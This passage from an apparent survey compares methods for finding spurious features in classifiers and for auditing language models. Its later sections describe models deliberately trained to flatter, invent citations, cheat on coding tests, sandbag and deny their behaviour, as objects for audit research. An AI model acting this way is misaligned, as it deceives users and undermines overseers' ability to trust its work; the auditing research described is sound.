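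*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method of this kind. The method computes a heat map for each image, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones, so the user can look at a few examples from each group instead of every map. If one knee map in a hundred is bright in the corner, those maps may form their own group, and the engineer needs to notice the corner only once. But because the method groups images only by their heat maps, a blur that leaves no mark on the maps will not produce a group.

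Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, rebuilt this method from its published description and applied it to a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. The method suggested nine groups, but the maps formed a mostly continuous cloud. Several groups highlighted the area around the glasses, and they could not tell whether the classifier was using the glasses or something beside them. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and the task was one where a shortcut can easily be right next to the real evidence. A tag in the corner of a radiograph would be an easier case because it is away from the evidence.

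Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2022), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, replaced the heat map with an experiment. They used photographs in which annotators had outlined every object, so a computer could hide one kind of object and count how many predictions changed. When it hid the people, the prediction for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time. For a group of images $G$ and an edit $T$, the measure is:

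$$P\big[\,\hat y(T(x)) \neq \hat y(x) \;\big|\; x \in G\,\big]$$

This resembles the spurious score, except that the computer can work through the annotated objects without anyone naming a suspect. With 80 kinds of object, there are 6,320 ways to pick one to predict and another to hide. The computer compares each photograph with an edited copy, so little differs between the two besides the hidden object. A person must still decide that a racket detector should not need people. The method also depends on the objects' outlines. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* leaves changes to attributes such as colour to future work.

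### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes its candidates from the model's own activations, so nobody has to outline anything. Single neurons make poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the activations $x$ at one layer as a longer list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

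$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negative values that remain. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the rebuilt activations $\hat x$ as close as possible to the originals. Another version drops TopK and adds a penalty on the total size of the features to the loss:

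$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat x - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ produces more zeros. Both versions are based on the idea that a large dataset covers very many concepts, while each sentence or image contains only a few.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. The model represents each token as 768 numbers. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has 6,144 features, and only eight can be active for any one token. One feature responds to statistics from sporting events.

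The features come without names. Peng and colleagues explain that researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate a feature strongly and others that do not, and ask what the first group has in common. To test the resulting name, a language model marks which further texts contain the named concept, and researchers check how well those marks match the feature's activations. In an SAE trained on news headlines, the names include economic inequality, drugs, and cats. A person who reads only the name depends on its being accurate, and a feature for the hospital tag could easily be given a name like "text in the corner" or "bright edge".

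### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

SAEs did badly in two large evaluations from 2025 that Peng and colleagues review. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the language model's activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than the SAE. Prompting and further training also worked better than the SAE for making a model write about a chosen concept. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

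Peng and colleagues argue that all of these tasks start from a concept somebody has already named, and that SAEs are strong when the concept is the output. In one study they cite, Movva and colleagues looked for what makes people click on headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, kept the features that predicted clicks and had a language model name them. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models or counts of short phrases, and raters found them more helpful. The same approach, applied to human ratings of chatbot answers, revealed that people often preferred toxic answers.

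The same tool could be poor at detecting a known concept and still help someone discover an unknown one. Its features are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain more information about a concept than the activations do. Anyone with labelled examples of hospital tags may as well train a classifier on the activations directly. But a feature that responds to only 60% of tagged radiographs, though a poor tag detector, could still lead the engineer to think of the tag. She could then label the tagged radiographs herself, or paste the tag onto others, without using the feature again.

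However, the two halves of the position rest on different kinds of evidence. The detection studies had a correct answer for every example, but nobody has a complete list of what makes people click, so the headline study can't show what the SAE missed. Movva is also one of the position paper's two lead authors. The paper acknowledges increasingly positive results for SAEs on known concepts, so the division is less clean than its slogan suggests. It also presents the discovery of spurious features in predictive models as a promising use, but doesn't test this on a model with a planted artifact. SAEs' ability to suggest good hypotheses about text seems well supported. It is plausible that they would also find a hospital tag, but this needs such a test.

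### Different features from the same data

A further objection is that two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different features if they start from different random seeds. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond SAEs*, using artificial activations built from known features. A TopK SAE recovered about 3,000 equally common features with an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but the similarity fell to 0.18 with about 12,000. Recovery also declined when some features were much rarer than others, as an artifact in a large dataset is likely to be.

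They trace part of the problem to the encoder, which has to compute the feature values in a single step. Their method instead solves a small optimization problem for each input. It recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, it made the features 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six kinds of SAE. Consistency and correct recovery went together on the artificial data, but two runs can also learn the same wrong features.

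This instability matters mainly when a run finds no fault, because a single run is then weak evidence that none exists. If a tag feature turns up in one run but not the next, an engineer can still paste the tag onto radiographs to determine whether the model relies on it. If each run independently has a 50% chance of learning the feature, three runs have an 87.5% chance of learning it at least once, but they also produce three times as many candidates to sort through.

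### Ranking 6,144 features

Nobody will read through thousands of features, so the ranking largely determines what a user finds. Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool, SAEfarer, that takes all the articles that activate a feature $j$ and computes how many of them have a chosen combination of predicted label $a$ and true label $b$:

$$r_j(a,b) = P(\hat y = a,\; y = b \mid \text{feature } j \text{ is active})$$

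A user who wants to know why the model mistakes technology articles for business ones sets $a$ to business and $b$ to science or technology, then looks at the features with the highest shares. She can also rank the features by all errors combined, or by how often the model predicts a given class, correctly or not.

Five PhD students who work on interpretability each explored the news classifier with this tool for 30 minutes. They found the rankings helpful. Some found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable, but the tool showed only a few words around each activation, so they couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong. Some features had no clear meaning, and others didn't respond as expected when students typed in their own text. One student said the quality of the SAEs would limit the tool. The researchers hadn't planted a fault and asked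 mainly about usability, so the study doesn't show how often a user would find a spurious feature.

A ranking by percentages also favours rare features. If the classifier is wrong about 10% of articles, a feature that is active in three articles has a one in 1,000 chance of coinciding with three errors. Among 1,000 such features, on average one would by chance have a 100% error rate and reach the top of the list. The tool displays how often each feature is active, which helps a careful user to notice such cases.

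### Five hundred findings from nothing

The same problem affects any search through many candidates. Suppose a computer tests 10,000 features unrelated to the label, each at the 5% significance level. About 5% of them, or 500, will pass by chance. If 50 other features are linked to the label and 40 of them pass, the engineer receives a list of about 540 features, of which about 93% are unrelated to the label.

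She could divide the 5% by the number of tests, which makes even one chance finding unlikely but discards many weak, real links. A common compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of chance findings among everything that passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which:

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

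The first $k$ features pass. If 40 of the 10,050 features pass with $\alpha$ at 0.05, the cutoff is about 0.0002. About two of the 10,000 irrelevant features would pass that cutoff by chance, compared with 500 at a cutoff of 0.05, so roughly 38 of the 40 are real. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence between them.

A second safeguard is to retest the candidate features on data that played no part in the search. Testing the 500 chance findings again at the 5% level on new radiographs would leave about 25. But neither safeguard separates spurious features from meaningful ones, since both kinds are truly linked to the diagnosis in the hospital's data.

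### From 625 patterns to nine

*UNMASK* combines these safeguards with a causal test for text classifiers. In its main experiment, the classifier reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Earlier research had shown that models solve this task partly by shortcuts, such as guessing "contradiction" when the second sentence contains a negation.

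A language model, GPT-4o, reads the examples in batches of 40 without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task should not depend on. For each pattern, it writes a description and a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. A second language model checks that the code matches the description. The pipeline produced 625 patterns from 5,000 examples, and kept 172 after removing duplicates and patterns with faulty code.

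The pipeline then tests each pattern against each of the three labels on 70% of the examples. It uses Fisher's exact test, which asks how often chance alone would produce a table at least as lopsided as the one observed. Suppose a pattern occurs in six of ten contradictions and in one of ten other pairs. If the seven occurrences had fallen at random among the 20 pairs, at least six would land on contradictions with probability:

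$$\frac{\binom{10}{6}\binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{7}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{7}} = \frac{2100 + 120}{77520} \approx 0.029$$

This would pass at the 5% level, but 172 patterns and three labels make 516 tests, and about 26 of them would pass by chance if no pattern mattered. After false discovery control, the largest p-value to pass was 0.00399, and at that cutoff only about two of the 516 would pass by chance if no pattern mattered. Patterns that passed had to pass again on the remaining 30% of the examples. The pipeline also dropped patterns that covered nearly all examples of a label or predicted it poorly, merged those that tended to occur together, and kept the ten with the highest scores.

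For the causal test, GPT-4o rewrites sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The code verifies that the pattern is gone, and the second language model works out the label of the new pair without seeing the old one. The pipeline then measures the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label $y_k$ when the original pair $x$ becomes the edited pair $x^{\text{cf}}$:

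$$\Delta p = p_\theta(y_k \mid x^{\text{cf}}) - p_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

A pattern counts as exploited if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Two widely used language models trained on this task, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on nine and six of the ten patterns. These are five of them:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average change, points | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
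|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" first, "never" or "no" second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

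The last pattern has the strongest link to its label, yet it is the only one for which the test found no reliance in either model. *UNMASK* concludes that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model exploits it. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. The average change of −7.4 points is close to the change for negation, which passed the test. The test had only 27 edited pairs, and by the paper's estimate, a test of that size would detect such an effect about a third of the time. The three patterns that affected BERT but not RoBERTa are better evidence, because both models learned from the same data.

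The edits are another possible source of error. A human reviewer found that five of 50 edits to sentence pairs had made the correct label less clearly right, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". A model that used no shortcut would rightly become less confident on those pairs. This probably doesn't explain the results for the three patterns that affected only BERT, since RoBERTa's output barely changed on the same edited sentences. When a sentence contains several patterns, the edit usually removes them together, so each measured change is an upper limit on the effect of a single pattern.

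It is debatable how far this counts as discovery, because the researchers chose a task with published shortcuts so that they could check the results, and GPT-4o may well have been trained on text describing those shortcuts. The prompt also mentions word choice, text length and comparisons between the two sentences as kinds of pattern to consider. When the search was repeated with another language model, gpt-oss-120b, it recovered nine of the ten patterns as candidates. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one generator, though the second model may have been trained on the same literature.

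The pipeline also has no human to judge whether a feature is spurious, which matters more on a second task, detecting toxic comments. There it found mentions of religious, ethnic and other groups without any labels for those groups. This is impressive, since mentioning Muslims, for example, does not make a comment toxic. But the pattern with the largest causal effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. Most people would call an insult relevant to toxicity, so the pipeline confirmed reliance on a feature that is arguably not spurious.

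### Changing one property of a generated face

Chen and colleagues' method, DETECT, finds candidate features by generating new images. Its generator turns a set of numbers, called channels, into a realistic photograph. Many channels control a recognizable property, such as eyebrow shape or lighting, and the generator for faces has 9,088 of them. DETECT selects the most promising channels by applying an attribution method to them instead of to the pixels. It then changes one channel at a time and keeps those whose change lowers the classifier's score for its prediction by at least 40%.

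A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then receives the original face, the changed face and a map of the difference. It assesses whether the change affects what the classifier is supposed to detect. If it does not, the channel is spurious. The list contains only features that have already changed the classifier's output, so much of the confirmation happens before this assessment.

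The researchers compared two classifiers that detect eyeglasses with over 99% accuracy: a ResNet-50 trained fully on the task, and SWAG, a large pretrained network with only its last layers trained on the task. Of the influential channels, 65% were relevant to glasses in the ResNet and 41% in SWAG, despite SWAG's reputation for resisting spurious features. The ResNet's main spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG's included face width, lighting and exposure. Heat maps cannot show properties like lighting and exposure.

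The exact ratios deserve some caution. The relevant and spurious channels add up to more than the number of channels selected for each classifier, so some channels seem to count as both. The list of spurious features for the ResNet also includes the style of the glasses' frame, which is related to glasses. Of the 450 channels that strongly affected SWAG's output for at least one face, only 60 did so for more than one. Nobody planted a fault in the classifiers, so the true list of spurious features is unknown.

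For knee radiographs, the engineer would need a generator that reproduces the hospital tag and can change it without changing the joint. Chen and colleagues also warn that a general vision-language model can't reliably judge relevance in medicine, so she would still need her radiologist.

### Six people choosing from the list

A concept bottleneck model scores an image for a set of concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone, so its concepts form a ready-made list of candidate features. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six computer science graduate students review such lists for two classification tasks, telling waterbirds from landbirds and cats from dogs, and flag the concepts that seemed spurious. Each concept was a set of similar image patches in one kind of model and a word or phrase, such as "harbor"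 or "hooked seabird beak", in the other.

Two students reviewed each model. With image patches, they agreed 97.9% of the time on birds and 82.4% on cats and dogs. With words, they agreed only 51.4% of the time on birds and 44.8% on cats and dogs. Reviewers can see in a patch what the model responded to, but they have to imagine it from a word such as "bridge". Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both students can overlook the same concept.

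The task was a fairly easy form of recognition. The instructions gave the example of a model that recognizes a wolf by the snow, so the students knew what kind of fault to expect. The researchers had also deliberately added possibly spurious concepts to the word list, which partly supplied the answers for the word-based models.

Recognizing the concepts was also not enough to repair the models. Deleting the flagged concepts from the word-based bird model lowered its accuracy on the group of images it handled worst, such as birds on an unusual background, from 25.8% to 13.9%. Ordinary retraining brought this accuracy to 33.2%, but the model replaced the deleted concepts with new background concepts, including water and bamboo. Retraining on data reweighted and altered to break the link between the flagged concepts and the label raised it to 51.9%. When GPT-3.5 judged the concepts instead of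 the students, the same procedure reached 58.3%. The results varied a lot between runs, so this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 judged better than the students, but its judgments were apparently good enough to be useful.

### Features outside the vocabulary

Each of these methods draws its candidates from a vocabulary and cannot propose anything outside it. A search that hides annotated objects cannot test the hospital tag if the annotators outlined only bones. ACE, which builds concepts from image segments, misses a blur that no segment isolates. An SAE can propose only the features it learned, and DETECT can propose only features its generator can vary. The students with the word list could not have flagged a tag because the list had no word for one.

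The choice of vocabulary can determine the result even when the statistics are the same. *UNMASK* compared its patterns for toxic comments with a simpler search that ranked single words by how strongly they were associated with the label. The ten top-ranked words were all insults and included none of the eight groups of people that the dataset's creators had marked as possible sources of bias. The patterns, which can combine many words in one condition, covered six of the eight, missing "male" and "female". Patterns written as code also miss some kinds of features, including topic and style.

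A longer vocabulary helps, but it adds candidates to test, and rare features then need stronger evidence to pass. Running methods with different vocabularies may be a better use of the engineer's time. An SAE trained on the network's activations might represent a blur with no outline, and a search over annotated objects might catch a tag that the SAE did not learn.

When a search returns no candidate features, the result is hard to interpret. *UNMASK* tested 95 patterns on one part of a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none passed. The answers may contain no surface signal, or they may contain one that the patterns cannot express, and the search cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

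## Why auditing turns on the unknown case

A hospital that plans to use the knee model may commission an audit and receive a report that lists no faults. That is good news only if the auditor would probably have found a fault that was there. Adebayo and colleagues built their study around a fault that the engineer has not thought of, and their results led them to call for a possibly quite different kind of method. The argument for judging explanations by this harder task has five steps:

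1. An audit should tell the hospital whether the model has a serious fault, not only whether it lacks the faults on a list.
2. Once someone has named a fault, an engineer can usually test for it directly, without an explanation.
3. The faults that remain after development are more often ones that nobody thought to test.
4. Explanations are therefore most useful if they can discover faults.
5. Success at confirming a named fault does not show that an explanation can discover one.

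### Checklists and the faults that get past them

A hospital has to decide about a model as a whole, and patients bear the risk of every fault, so someone has to estimate how likely the model is to have faults the audit didn't check for. No audit can rule out every possible fault, so an auditor might reasonably promise only to work through a list. This is honest if the report states its limits, but it doesn't provide that estimate.

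A more serious objection is that artifacts recur, and if most faults are repeats, engineers could catch most of them with a checklist. Image models have repeatedly relied on tags, scanner types and photographic backgrounds, and text classifiers have long relied on negation words. An engineer who had never seen the knee data could take "letters or markers near the edge" from a checklist and test for the tag the same day.

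That still doesn't settle which faults are left at the end. Let $u$ be the share of all faults that are not on the list, and let $m_u$ and $m_l$ be the shares of unlisted and listed faults that the developers miss. The unlisted share of the surviving faults is:

$$\frac{u\,m_u}{u\,m_u + (1-u)\,m_l}$$

Suppose only 100 of 1,000 faults are missing from the developers' checklist. If the developers catch 95% of the listed faults and happen to find 20% of the unlisted ones, 45 listed and 80 unlisted faults remain, so 64% of the remaining faults are unlisted. If they use the checklist carelessly and catch only 80% of the listed faults, 180 of those remain and the unlisted share drops to 31%. So most of the remaining faults may be unforeseen when a careful team built the model. If the team was careless, most may be familiar, and the hospital would gain more from someone who works through the checklist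 properly.

Every spurious feature on a checklist first had to be discovered. Engineers can look for Zech and colleagues' metal token because heat maps revealed it in 2018. When a spurious feature recurs, discovering it is more valuable because the finding protects many later models, but not every audit then has to make its own discoveries. New discoveries are most needed where the data are new, for example when a hospital contributes radiographs for the first time.

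### After a fault has a name

Testing directly for a suspected fault is often easier with text than with images, because text still looks natural after a few words change. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested clinical language models on sets of patient descriptions that differed only in whether they mentioned a detail such as the patient's gender. They could count how often the detail led to the biased answer.

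If pasting in the tag moves 90% of untagged knees to grade 2, the engineer has confirmed the fault, but she still has to find the training images responsible and repair the model. Explanations are useful here. A ranking of training images can lead her to the tagged ones, and a heat map may show that the model responds to the tag's border and not to its letters.

But she can often manage without explanations. She can search the training set for tags, crop them out, retrain the model and repeat the count. Repairs guided by heat maps can also mislead her, as when Dembinsky and colleagues' penalty changed the maps more than it improved the model. Explanations can still help with a known fault, so the objection narrows the argument to a claim about order, that someone must find a fault before anyone can repair it.

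### Planted triggers in image classifiers

Confirmation tests are still useful for ruling out bad methods, because a method that misses a tag when the engineer knows where to look will hardly help her when she doesn't. Passing such a test is less informative than failing it, because the tester has already supplied an image containing the artifact.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that any method that works from a dataset can only reveal features the user can already sample. They think this is partly why interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs.

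In one study, researchers planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50. For example, a fork anywhere in a photograph made the network more likely to answer "cicada". Even on images that contained a trigger, most of the 16 attribution methods tested struggled to mark it better than a simple edge detector. The researchers then tested methods that don't need an image with the trigger, because they generate a picture from scratch to push the network towards a chosen class. People looked at these pictures and picked the trigger from eight options. With the best method they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but choosing from a list only tests recognition, so this result doesn't show that people could identify an unknown trigger without a list.

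A later competition came closer to discovery. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that five teams tried to name four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) using any method, without a list of options. Of the 20 guesses, 15 were right, and two teams found all four triggers.

This is good evidence that discovery is not hopeless. But the teams had a lot of help. They knew there were four triggers, that each was a natural object, and which class each one led to. The two teams that found all four also compared the faulty network with a clean one, which the engineer does not have. Triggers that changed the style of the whole picture remained hard for people to identify even from a list of options, much like the blur in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

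### What a clean report is worth

The value of finding nothing depends on how often the audit finds faults that exist. Let $q$ be the chance of a fault before the audit, $H$ the share of faulty models that the audit flags, and $F$ the share of sound models that it flags. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is:

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{q\,(1-H)}{q\,(1-H) + (1-q)(1-F)}$$

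With a 20% chance of a fault beforehand and a false alarm rate of 10%, the results are:

| Faulty models that the audit flags | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 16% | 43% |
| 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 80% | 5% | 67% |
| 95% | 1.4% | 70% |

If an audit that detects 30% of faults finds nothing, the risk that the hospital's model is faulty hardly changes. If the audit detects 95% of faults, finding nothing reduces that risk to about a fourteenth of what it was. In the first row, the audit flags faulty and sound models equally often, so its result gives no information about whether a model is faulty.

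Detection rates of 30% and 95% could describe the same audit. Suppose an auditor catches 95% of the faults on her checklist and none of the others. If the list covers every possible fault, a clean report leaves a risk of 1.4%. If it covers slightly less than a third of them, she catches 30% of all faults and the remaining risk is 16%. Her tests of known artifacts would give the same excellent results in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the hospital would need to know how many faults are missing from the list, or how well the auditor finds faults that aren't on it. This seems the best reason to care about discovery, and it applies to any auditing method.

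*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an AI agent that looks for signs that someone has fine-tuned a language model for harmful use. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. If 20% of models were harmful, a flag would raise the chance that a given model is harmful to about 93%, but a clean report would only lower it to about 10%. When the agent could only question the models, it detected 1.4% of the harmful cases at the same false alarm rate, so a clean report would barely lower the chance.

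More tools did not always help. One combination of four tools detected only 4.2% of the cases at that false alarm rate, though adding the ability to run code raised this to 56.2%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a clean report is more trustworthy because she used more methods.

### AuditBench and discovery without explanations

An engineer might also discover faults by trying many inputs and reading the answers, without any explanation of how the model produced them, so the value of discovering faults doesn't by itself show that explanations are valuable. Audits of language models provide some of the most direct evidence on this objection, because researchers have compared both approaches on the same models.

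In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some copies always flatter the user, and others invent citations about AI safety. Most of the behaviours are habits rather than spurious features. The closest to a spurious feature is giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, since that detail should not affect the model's judgment. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour. They also trained the models in two ways not to admit to the behaviour. Combining the 14 behaviours with these methods gave 56 models.

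An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model without knowing the behaviour or having a list of candidates. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any was right. This standard is lenient, but it measures discovery. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

Black-box tools change how the agent prompts the model or samples its answers. White-box tools read or alter the model's internal activations, so they are the closest equivalent here to the explanations an engineer would use. These are some of the overall success rates:

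| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion alone | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Many automatic text completions | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many automatic user messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many automatic prefills | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
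| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside the chat format. The agent achieved little with these options by itself. It did much better when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the answers.

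White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker kind of training against confession. With the stronger kind, they lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points. Even at their best, they did worse than the automated black-box tools.

An auditor discovers more about these models by prompting them widely than by examining their internals. Discovery may still be the most important part of an audit, but whether explanations are worth using for it depends on how they compare with a good search of the model's behaviour. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of either kind of tool.

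The agent also failed in some runs where a tool had pointed to the answer. One model cheats on coding tasks by writing the expected test results into its program. For this model, an SAE produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with generating the right one from a large space of possibilities.

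Their own tests suggest that knowing which behaviour to look for makes it easier to find. When they wrote scenarios for a specific behaviour, all 56 models showed it more than the original Llama did. The agents, which weren't told what to look for, found the behaviour in 58% of runs at best.

The comparison is rough, because a behaviour can be measurable but too weak to notice. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama models, but weak behaviours could also explain some of the failures to discover a behaviour there.

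Searching through behaviour is also limited to behaviour that appears in the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

### Blind auditors and models without a quirk

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark's success rates do not show how often an agent would wrongly flag a model that has none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* included three harmless models to test for such false alarms. One of them overused double negatives and repeated the options of multiple-choice questions. A model that did underperform on purpose had the same two quirks, so an auditor could not use them to tell the two models apart.

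In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) measured false alarms on an unmodified Llama model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 50 of a model's answers to questions such as what makes it different from other assistants. Without a list of candidate quirks, Sonnet had to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none.

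Sonnet judged 50 answers at a time from the unmodified model. When the model's instructions encouraged honesty, Sonnet concluded in only 49% of draws that the model had no hidden quirk. The figure was 53% when the instructions just gave the model a fictional identity, and only 8% when they forbade it to deny having goals.

The strict instructions also made real quirks easier to find. From three answers, Sonnet identified at least the topic of an AuditBench model's quirk in 38% of draws with the strict instructions, compared with 21% and 25% with the other two sets of instructions. So stricter instructions lead a model to report more quirks, both real and invented, just as a warning can make people reject both faulty and clean models more often.

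At these rates, a verdict that a model has a quirk gives the hospital little information on its own. Suppose 20% of models are faulty and Sonnet flags all of them. A flag would raise the chance of a fault from 20% to 33% if Sonnet also flagged half of the sound models, but only to 21% if it flagged 92% of them. A verdict of "no quirk" could still be very useful. If Sonnet gave it to 5% of the faulty models and half of the sound ones, it would lower the chance of a fault to about 2.4%, but fewer than half of the models would receive it.

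The descriptions are more informative than the verdict. When Sonnet flagged the unmodified model, it typically described a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which could apply to almost any chatbot. An auditor who accepted only specific, testable faults would discard many of these descriptions. Some may also be accurate, because ordinary training may have left the unmodified model with unwelcome habits even though it has no implanted quirk. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that agents can find such habits too.

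Prasanna and colleagues also tried to make quirks easier to discover by training a fresh copy of Llama on a faulty model's ordinary answers. The copies picked up the quirk and disclosed it more readily. With the strict instructions, three answers from a copy revealed at least the topic in 78% of draws, compared with 38% for the originals. But with 50 answers, Sonnet described the quirk exactly in 49% of draws for the copies and 62% for the originals. For one copy, it usually noticed the advocacy for animal welfare but missed that the model withholds information from people who might harm animals. An engineer who learned only that "something about the hospital" affects the knee model would likewise have a useful lead but would still have to find the tag.

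### Implanted and natural faults

Researchers implant faults in models because scoring an audit requires knowing the right answer. But Minder and colleagues found that training a model almost entirely on one subject can leave strong traces in its activations. A natural fault may leave no such traces, so success on implanted faults may overstate how well a method works.

How a fault is implanted affects how easy it is to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the quirks still differed widely in how easy they were to detect from the models' activations. A quirk was usually among the hardest to find when they mixed it into the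 model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise.

Quirks that a model had learned from another model's answers were also hard to detect. An agent using activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified these quirks 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models.

Wang and colleagues tested faults that are much closer to spurious features. They trained clinical language models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to treat young patients more aggressively, or to give Asian patients lower doses. An agent then audited 163 of these models without knowing the bias. It found the racial bias most reliably, followed by gender and then age. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering the models towards honesty made the agent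 worse at finding the age bias.

When the agent had no white-box tools, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often the models' written reasoning mentioned the bias. Reading the answers therefore worked best when the reasoning mentioned the bias, but an image classifier produces no written reasoning. The agent also started with ten answers in which the bias was present, while an engineer with no suspicion would have to come across such cases herself.

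Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had implanted. They ran language models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model flag unexpected answers. An agent then edited each prompt to find the cause. In 26 of 30 answers, for example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function that draws random numbers. Its parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use "max" as an upper limit. When they were renamed "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30 answers.

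The researchers used these experiments to test three white-box tools: activation oracles, SAEs and a method that describes activations in words. A second agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could consult a tool but could not run the edit. None of the tools improved its predictions. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect, they changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across a range of settings on Gemma.

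Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. An implanted quirk often appears in the activations as a topic that nobody has mentioned, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so finding it in the activations is no surprise. The tools often described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The method that describes activations in words stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A hospital tag would raise the same problem, because a network could represent the tag on every tagged radiograph whether or not the tag affects the grade.

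This is a reason for caution about applying results on implanted faults to natural ones, but it isn't conclusive, because the study differed from AuditBench in its task as well as in the type of fault. AuditBench's agents had to discover a behaviour, whereas this agent was told the behaviour and the suspected cause and only had to judge whether they were connected, which is close to confirmation. Researchers could separate the effects of these two differences by giving agents the same prediction task on implanted quirks, or by having them search for natural faults with and without the tools.

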